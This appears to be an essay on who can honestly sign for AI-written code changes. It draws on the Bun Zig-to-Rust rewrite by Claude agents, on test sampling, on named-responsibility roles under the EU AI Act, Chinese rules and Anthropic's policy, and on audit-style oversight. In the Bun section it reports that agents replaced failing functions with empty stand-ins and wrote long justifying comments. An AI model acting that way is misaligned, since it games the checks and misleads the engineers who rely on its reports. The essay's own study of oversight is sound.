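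### Half a million lines in eleven days

Some AI-made changes are too big for anyone to read. Bun is a program that runs software written in JavaScript, and Anthropic's Claude Code depends on it. In May 2026, Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, had AI agents translate it from the programming language Zig into Rust. He wanted to stop recurring crashes and memory leaks that came largely from managing memory by hand in Zig. Sumner explains how he did it in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026). Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025, and he used an unreleased Anthropic model, so he is also describing his employer's product.

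The original program had 535,496 lines, not counting comments. The translation took eleven days, with one engineer supervising up to about 64 copies of Claude at once. At an assumed rate of 400 lines an hour, a reviewer would need about 1,340 hours to read that much code, or 122 hours a day for the eleven days. The change that Sumner merged added 1,009,272 lines, which would take 229 hours a day to read at the same rate. Even reading ten times as fast, at more than one line a second, the reviewer would need 23 hours a day.

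So before any translation began, Sumner spent about three hours working out with Claude how each pattern in Zig should look in Rust. Claude wrote down the rules, other copies of Claude checked them, and Sumner read them over. He then tried the process on three files before running it on all 1,448.

For each piece of code, one copy of Claude wrote the translation and at least two others checked it for mistakes. The reviewing copies saw the changed code without the writer's reasoning and had instructions to assume it was wrong. In one case, the new code handed a block of memory to another library to close later, but freed the block immediately. The library would have kept using the freed memory and then freed it again. The code compiled and looked plausible, but a reviewing copy caught the error before the merge.

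The agents also took shortcuts. When Sumner asked for code that compiled, they replaced some of the functions that wouldn't compile with empty stand-ins and wrote long comments to justify their workarounds. He came to treat a long explanation as a sign of a fault, and told the reviewing copies to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to defend it. This is one engineer's experience, not a controlled study, but it is a useful warning about AI explanations.

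His most important evidence was Bun's existing test suite, which makes more than a million checks. The team had written it in TypeScript, rather than Zig or Rust, so it could test the new program exactly as it had tested the old one. Sumner merged the translation once every test passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor. He reports that nobody skipped or deleted any tests, and that he personally confirmed they were running. He also read a lot of the code, with the Zig and Rust versions side by side, and checked that the reviewing agents were catching real discrepancies.

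It seems to have worked well. By July the team knew of 19 faults that the translation had introduced and had fixed them all. The new version also fixed 128 bugs in the old one. Claude Code switched to the Rust version on 17 June, about five weeks after the merge, and Sumner says barely anyone noticed. Willison (2026), a programmer, found a version number in his own copy of Claude Code that fits this account.

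Two of the 19 faults show what reading the code can and can't catch. The old program could store up to about 8.4 million long file names. In the translation, an agent set a temporary limit of 270,272, which some real projects exceeded, and left a comment saying it was temporary. Anyone who read that line attentively would have caught the fault.

The other fault involved an instruction to register a file, which was inside a check that a condition held. In Zig, the program always carries out the code inside such a check. The agent translated it into a Rust check that is removed from the finished program, along with everything inside it. The two lines look nearly identical, and the translation worked in the test version that developers run. An engineer who compared them side by side could easily have approved the change, especially if she knew Zig well.

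When Sumner merged this change, he could truthfully have signed a statement that the new program passed the full test suite on six platforms, that AI reviewers had examined the translated code under rules he had read, that he had compared parts of it with the original himself, and that he knew of no reason to stop. He couldn't have said that he had read all the code, as LLVM's standard requires, or promised that the new program behaved like the old one in every case.

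Sumner says that at the merge he was confident enough to commit to the rewrite, but not yet confident enough to release it. A single "approved" would have hidden that difference, and if a penalty had been attached to it, he would not have known whether he was liable for the decision to commit or the decision to release.

### Knowing without reading every line

Sumner could reply that he understood the change well. He wrote the first version of Bun himself and knew how its parts fitted together, and he argues that anyone who understands the Zig code understands a mechanical translation of it. A person can understand a program without knowing every line. The manager of a large software team hasn't read all of its code either, and an EU Qualified Person doesn't watch every tablet being pressed, although she needs detailed knowledge of the steps she is responsible for.

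This reply is mostly right, but Sumner had advantages that many signatories lack. The old program defined what the new one should do, and people had built the tests before the AI system started the translation. The overdraft engineer may be approving a new way of charging customers, in code she has never worked on, with tests that came from the same AI system as the code. How much she can know about the code without reading all of it depends on what other evidence she has.

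Tests show her what the code does in the cases that someone ran. If those cases are a random sample, she can also estimate an upper limit on the error rate across all accounts. Suppose the bank picks 3,000 accounts at random, its staff work out the correct charge for each from the published terms, and the code gets all 3,000 right. If the code were wrong for one account in 1,000, it would have only a 5% chance of passing. She can therefore be fairly confident that the error rate is below one in 1,000, but a bank with 100,000 customers could still make almost a hundred wrong charges.

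Working out 3,000 charges by hand is a lot of work. If the change is only supposed to make the code faster, she can use the old code's results as the right answers and check the new code against them on every account the bank has. This doesn't work for a new charge, because the old code doesn't calculate it.

The source of the tests matters more than their number. Say the bank's terms waive the charge if a customer is back in credit by midnight, but the AI system misreads the deadline as the close of business. It writes code that charges customers who pay at 8 p.m., and a test that confirms the charge. The test passes, and so would a hundred more based on the same misreading. The engineer could find this fault in a minute by checking one example against the terms, without reading any code.

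A mathematical proof can cover every case. An engineer or an AI system writes down a property that the code must have, such as "no customer pays more than £20 a month in overdraft charges", and proves that the code has it for every possible account. A separate program checks each step of the proof. The signatory doesn't have to follow the code or the proof, but she has to read the property and decide whether it is the one she wants. For example, code that charged every customer exactly £20 a month would satisfy the overdraft property. She also has to trust the checking program and the proof's assumptions about the rest of the bank's systems.

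Bun has a limited guarantee of this kind. Rust's compiler, which turns the code into a program a computer can run, rejects ordinary code that uses memory after freeing it, so Sumner didn't need to search most of the translation for that mistake. But about 4% of the code is in blocks marked "unsafe", where the programmer has to do some of the compiler's checks, and many of these blocks deal with libraries in other languages. The reviewing agent caught a memory error that the compiler had missed because the compiler couldn't check what the other library would do with the memory. A signatory who knows which code a guarantee doesn't cover can spend her time reading that code.

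A written rationale helps the signer least by itself. It contains the author's claims about the change, and an AI system can write a fluent one for code that doesn't work. It becomes useful when it includes a claim she can check. "This improves the handling of charges" is too vague to test. If the rationale is "Customers with two accounts will pay one charge instead of two, and nobody else's charge will change", she can run last month's accounts through the old and new code and look for anyone else whose charge changed. The kernel's guidelines ask contributors to disclose how they tested a change and, if a few prompts produced most of the code, to include those prompts. A reviewer can then compare the prompts with the submitted code.

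In an hour, the overdraft engineer could read all four hundred lines once at the assumed rate, but she would have no time for anything else. She might do better to read the forty lines that decide who pays, check a dozen difficult customer cases against the terms, and compare old and new charges on last month's accounts. She could then sign a statement listing what she checked and which lines she didn't read. This would sound less impressive than "I have reviewed this change and understand it", but someone could later check whether it was true. If she doesn't have time for the checks, she has a specific reason to refuse to sign, which her manager will find harder to dismiss than general unease about the code.

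## Signing for each change or answering for the process

The overdraft engineer can honestly sign for one change if she has an hour to examine it. A bank that releases a thousand AI-made changes a day would need a thousand such hours daily, so it has to decide whether its signatories sign for each change, for the process that writes and checks the changes, or for the whole framework of rules, staff and budgets behind that process.

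### Three places to put the name

The EU Qualified Person signs for each batch, but she relies on the company's quality system for most of what she certifies, and sometimes on tests of other batches. Under the European Commission's Annex 16, when several imported batches come from the same bulk product, Qualified Persons may base their decisions on laboratory tests of the first one, if the company has documented why this is safe. The company may also take its test samples at the foreign factory, but it should then periodically test random samples of the imported goods to justify relying on the foreign samples.

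When a named person has to sign each change, somebody can stop that change. But signing takes time, and people who review changes one by one can miss a fault that two changes produce together. Suppose the bank credits payments as soon as they arrive and calculates overdraft charges at 7 a.m. One change delays the crediting until 6 a.m., and another moves the calculation to midnight. Neither change alone would cause a customer who paid at 8 p.m. to be charged, but the two together would, and two careful engineers could each approve one of them without noticing the problem.

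Someone who signs for the process has a better chance of preventing this, because she can ask how the bank tests changes in combination. Banks already do something similar with models. Under the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Model risk management principles for banks* (SS1/23, 2023), a model owner is accountable for getting her model validated and monitored, but she doesn't sign for each overdraft limit the model sets. The bank gives up knowledge of individual cases, so it may have to tell a customer that nobody checked the decision about him.

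The UK senior manager, who answers only for the framework, is even further from the work. She can do things the engineer can't, such as hiring twenty reviewers or halving the number of releases. But she learns about faults through reports, and Carlos Abarca's case at TSB shows that people can write confident reports about unfinished work. The bank should also assess itself against the principles at least once a year. The results go to its board, and the Prudential Regulation Authority doesn't expect to see them routinely.

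### A thousand changes a day

If a bank releases 1,000 AI-made changes a day and an engineer must sign for each one after a 15-minute review, the reviews take 250 hours a day. If each reviewer can read code attentively for six hours a day, the bank needs about 42 reviewers. If ten of the changes are bad and the reviewers catch half of them, the bank still releases five bad changes that day.

Suppose instead that one person signs for the process, and her staff examine a random sample of 100 of the 1,000 changes. This takes 25 hours, the work of between four and five reviewers. If ten of the 1,000 changes are bad, each has a one-in-ten chance of being in the sample. The chance that the sample misses all ten is roughly 0.9 to the power of 10, or 35%, so the chance that it includes at least one is about 65%. If only one change is bad, the chance that the sample includes it is 10%.

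Reviewers can still miss the fault in a change they check. If they catch half of the bad changes they see, the chance that they find at least one of the ten falls from 65% to about 40%. On average they stop one bad change every two days, compared with five a day when engineers sign for every change.

Sampling is therefore a poor way to keep bad changes out, but it is much better for finding out how well the process works, because the evidence accumulates. If the process keeps producing ten bad changes a day, the chance that the reviewers find none in five days is about 0.6 to the power of 5, or 8%. By then the person who signs for the process will very probably know that something is wrong and can correct the cause.

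Even if all 100 sampled changes are sound, and the reviewers would have spotted any fault, she can say with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 30 of the day's 1,000 changes were bad. She could honestly sign a statement saying so, and the bank would have to decide whether that was good enough.

Rare faults are much harder to find this way. For a 95% chance of including at least one of ten bad changes, the staff need to examine about 260 of the 1,000. For the same chance of including a single bad change, they need to examine 950, so sampling saves them little work. Suppose the AI system makes one change a year that would wipe the records of every account. A daily sample of 100 would miss it nine times out of ten, and the bank would have had no warning from the clean samples during the rest of the year. The bank needs either backups and slow rollouts to limit the damage any one change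 can do, or a way to send the dangerous changes to a person.

Sorting changes by risk is an attempt at the latter. Say the bank marks 50 of the 1,000 changes as high-risk because they affect charges, payments or customer records. An engineer spends an hour examining each of these and signs for it, and other staff spend 15 minutes on each of 100 changes sampled from the remaining 950. This takes 75 hours, so the bank needs about 13 reviewers instead of 42. If the sorting puts 90% of disastrous changes in the high-risk group, people will examine about 91% of disastrous changes, compared with 10% under random sampling.

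The whole benefit depends on sorting changes correctly, so somebody has to check the sorting too. Under SS1/23, banks rate each model by its complexity and by how much depends on it, such as the number of customers it affects. Higher-risk models get more rigorous validation. The owner has to make sure her model is in the right tier, and validators independently reassess the rating. A bank could check the sorting of code changes in a similar way, by sampling those rated low-risk and reviewing whether each belonged there. Otherwise, a dangerous change wrongly rated low-risk would bypass everyone who might have stopped it.

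Anthropic sorts some of its research in a similar way. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company assesses the safety of significant algorithmic advances, and how well it can monitor them, before using them in training. Whoever decides which advances are "significant" presumably has more influence over safety than anyone who assesses them afterwards.

### People whom AI rules already name

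Whether the named person signs for each change or answers for the process, she needs the power to refuse, protection from dismissal for using it, access to evidence and a manageable workload. If the bank wants her to be personally liable, she also needs to face a penalty. The EU, China and Anthropic all have rules that assign people to AI systems, but none of them provides all five.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, such as those that assess people's creditworthiness. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias, override their output and stop them. Article 26(2) requires organisations that use the systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority", and to support them. If a system identifies people remotely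 from biometric data such as their faces, two people must generally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

On paper, the AI Act gives the overseer a strong power to refuse, but it doesn't protect her job if she stops a profitable system too often. EU law already has such a rule for data protection officers, whom the General Data Protection Regulation forbids companies to dismiss or penalise for doing their job. The AI Act also sets no limit on how many decisions one person may oversee, though someone with 400 a day could argue that she lacks the necessary support. The organisation can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, but the overseer faces no penalty under the Act.

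These duties don't apply yet. An amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, as National Law Review reported. Even then, the duties won't cover the overdraft engineer's approvals, because the Act regulates AI systems and ordinary code doesn't become an AI system merely because an AI system wrote it.

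Since March 2022, companies in China whose recommendation algorithms could sway public opinion have had to register them with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator. The registration includes the name of the person responsible for algorithm security. Companies must also have specialist staff suited to the scale of the service, which sets at least a rough limit on workload.

However, the 2022 rules don't give the named person a right to stop an algorithm, nor do they protect her job if she tries. Under these rules the authorities can fine the company up to 100,000 yuan (roughly $14,000), and under China's Cybersecurity Law they can also fine managers who are directly responsible for a violation. On paper, then, she could be penalized without having any power to refuse, which would make her convenient to blame. Her real power probably depends on her seniority.

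Anthropic voluntarily created the role of Responsible Scaling Officer, who is responsible for implementing its main safety policy, the *Responsible Scaling Policy*. Under the policy, the officer approves relevant decisions to develop or deploy models, reviews major contracts, and checks whether there are enough resources to implement the policy. The officer and the chief executive also approve the risk reports that the company publishes every three to six months, which explain the dangers of its models and why it is going ahead with them. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* identified the officer in November 2026 as Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the company.

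Both men must approve a risk report, so McCandlish can apparently block one by withholding his approval. The policy's governance rules don't explain what happens if the two disagree. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve the report if the company's case for going ahead depends largely on other developers' models being risky too.

McCandlish has good access to evidence, because he receives the full risk report, colleagues' criticism of it and any available outside comments. A few reports a year are also a light load compared with 24 code changes a day, though the policy doesn't limit his other duties. The difficulty is how much each approval covers. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a warning in Anthropic's stock market filing that the company "may lose visibility across certain processes" as Claude speeds up the company's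 research, until people find those processes difficult to understand and control. Even with unlimited time, McCandlish might not know enough about such a process to answer for it.

The governance rules protect employees from retaliation for reporting breaches of the policy, but they don't protect the officer from dismissal for refusing an approval. They also set no penalty for approving something he shouldn't have. He may be hard to dismiss because he is a co-founder. But he presumably owns a large stake in a company that was preparing to sell shares to the public, so a refusal could cost him a lot of money. The policy bars outside reviewers of the risk reports from having any financial interest in Anthropic.

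He can also help change the standard he has to meet, whereas a QP can't propose a new version of Annex 16 when a batch falls short. He and the chief executive propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. The change log from Anthropic (2026) lists four versions that took effect between February and May. Frequent revision is reasonable in a new field, and some of these changes made oversight stricter. One let the trust request outside reviews of risk reports and veto the choice of reviewers.

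The table compares these roles with the QP's.

| Role | Power to refuse | Protection from dismissal | Access to evidence | Limit on load | Personal penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overseer under the EU AI Act | Can override or stop the system | None | The system's design must let her interpret its output | None | None |
| Person responsible for algorithm security in China | None stated | None stated | None stated | Staff must suit the scale of the service | Possible fine under the Cybersecurity Law |
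| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer | Approves model decisions and risk reports | None stated | Full risk reports and criticism of them | None stated | None stated |
| EU Qualified Person | A batch can't go on sale without her certificate | Her employer must tell the authority if it replaces her unexpectedly | Batch records, test results and audit reports | Only for decentralised sites, under the 2026 reform | Suspension |

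None of the AI roles has protection from dismissal. One way around this is for someone the company doesn't employ to hold the power to refuse a release. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlines a possible law with five principles, including independent auditing and evaluators who work inside AI companies with the access of an employee. According to Mathur, regulators could block a release, or even internal use of a model, if they judged the risk unacceptable. Personal liability isn't one of the five principles.

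### How to find out whether anyone is looking

A bank can test whether signing has become a formality by planting faults, and the volume of AI-made changes makes this easier. If it plants five a day among the 1,000 changes, it will have planted about 1,250 in a working year, enough to estimate the reviewers' overall catch rate to within about three percentage points. Each of the 42 reviewers will have met only about 30 of them, so her true rate could be as much as 18 points above or below her score. The bank can therefore judge quite precisely whether the process works, but it can reliably identify only those reviewers who miss nearly everything.

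For many years, airports have used software that inserts pictures of weapons into the X-ray images of real bags. The screener is told afterwards that it was a test. These tests measure screeners' performance and may also keep them alert, because people get worse at finding things that seldom appear. In a laboratory experiment that Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues published in 2005, volunteers searching cluttered pictures missed 7% of targets when half of the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one picture in 100 did. A reviewer of good AI-made code also seldom sees a fault, and planting some would make faults a little more common.

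The planted faults have to resemble the ones that matter, though. In 2015 ABC News reported that undercover investigators had got mock explosives or banned weapons past American airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts, although the screeners' machines had been showing them test images for years. The investigators were trying to avoid detection, so screeners would probably have caught an ordinary passenger with a forgotten knife more often. A bank can expect a similar result if the team that runs its review process also designs the planted faults, since people rarely think to test for mistakes they don't know they make.

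Publishing refusal rates takes less work, but the numbers are easy to misread. The US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which rules in secret on government requests to spy on people, approves more than 99% of them, and critics have long called it a rubber stamp. In 2013 its chief judge had the court count how many requests changed substantially before approval, and over three months 24.4% did. A bank should also publish how many changes its engineers send back for correction, since good reviewers often get a problem fixed without formally refusing the change. But if the bank rewards engineers for a high number, they can raise it by sending back changes over spelling mistakes, so it should compare the number with the share of planted faults they catch.

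The most direct test is to redo some of the reviews, as American audit inspectors do when they reopen audits that a partner has approved. In 2023 the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board found that auditors hadn't gathered enough evidence to support their opinion in 46% of the audits it examined. The figure for 2024 was 39%. The inspectors deliberately choose riskier audits, and an opinion can be right even if the evidence for it is thin. But these partners were named and could lose their careers, so the figures suggest that making someone liable for a signature doesn't guarantee a substantive review.

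Inspection may do more than naming the person responsible. Phillip Lamoreaux (2016) studied foreign auditors of companies listed in the United States, including auditors based in countries whose governments kept American inspectors out. Auditors whom the inspectors could reach were more likely to warn that a company might fail, and they reported more weaknesses in companies' financial controls. The countries differed in other ways too, so the study doesn't prove that inspection caused the difference. But it fits the weak results from naming American audit partners, who already faced inspection before their names were published.

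Anthropic has let outsiders redo part of one of its risk reports. The public version of its August 2026 report put the acceleration of its AI progress at "less than a factor of 2", and a doubling would meet a threshold in its safety policy. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, read the unredacted version. According to Zinner, METR calculated from the report's figures that the factor was 1.97, and thought the public version understated the acceleration. METR considered it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by mid-July, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it hadn't. In November Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

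METR could question the conclusion because it had the evidence behind it. Anthropic's redactions limited what METR could make public, but METR still told readers something they couldn't have learned from the published report. The policy also provides for a third party to review compliance about once a year, but that review covers procedure, "not substantive outcomes". The reviewer could confirm that the chief executive and McCandlish had approved every risk report, but would not have to judge whether they were right to approve them.

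A bank that audits its signatories could make the same mistake by checking only that each change has an approval. It would learn more by having an independent engineer reopen 50 randomly chosen high-risk approved changes a month and spend two hours on each. The engineer would ask the signatory which checks they had done, then repeat some of them. This would take 100 hours a month, less than half the time 42 reviewers spend in a single day.
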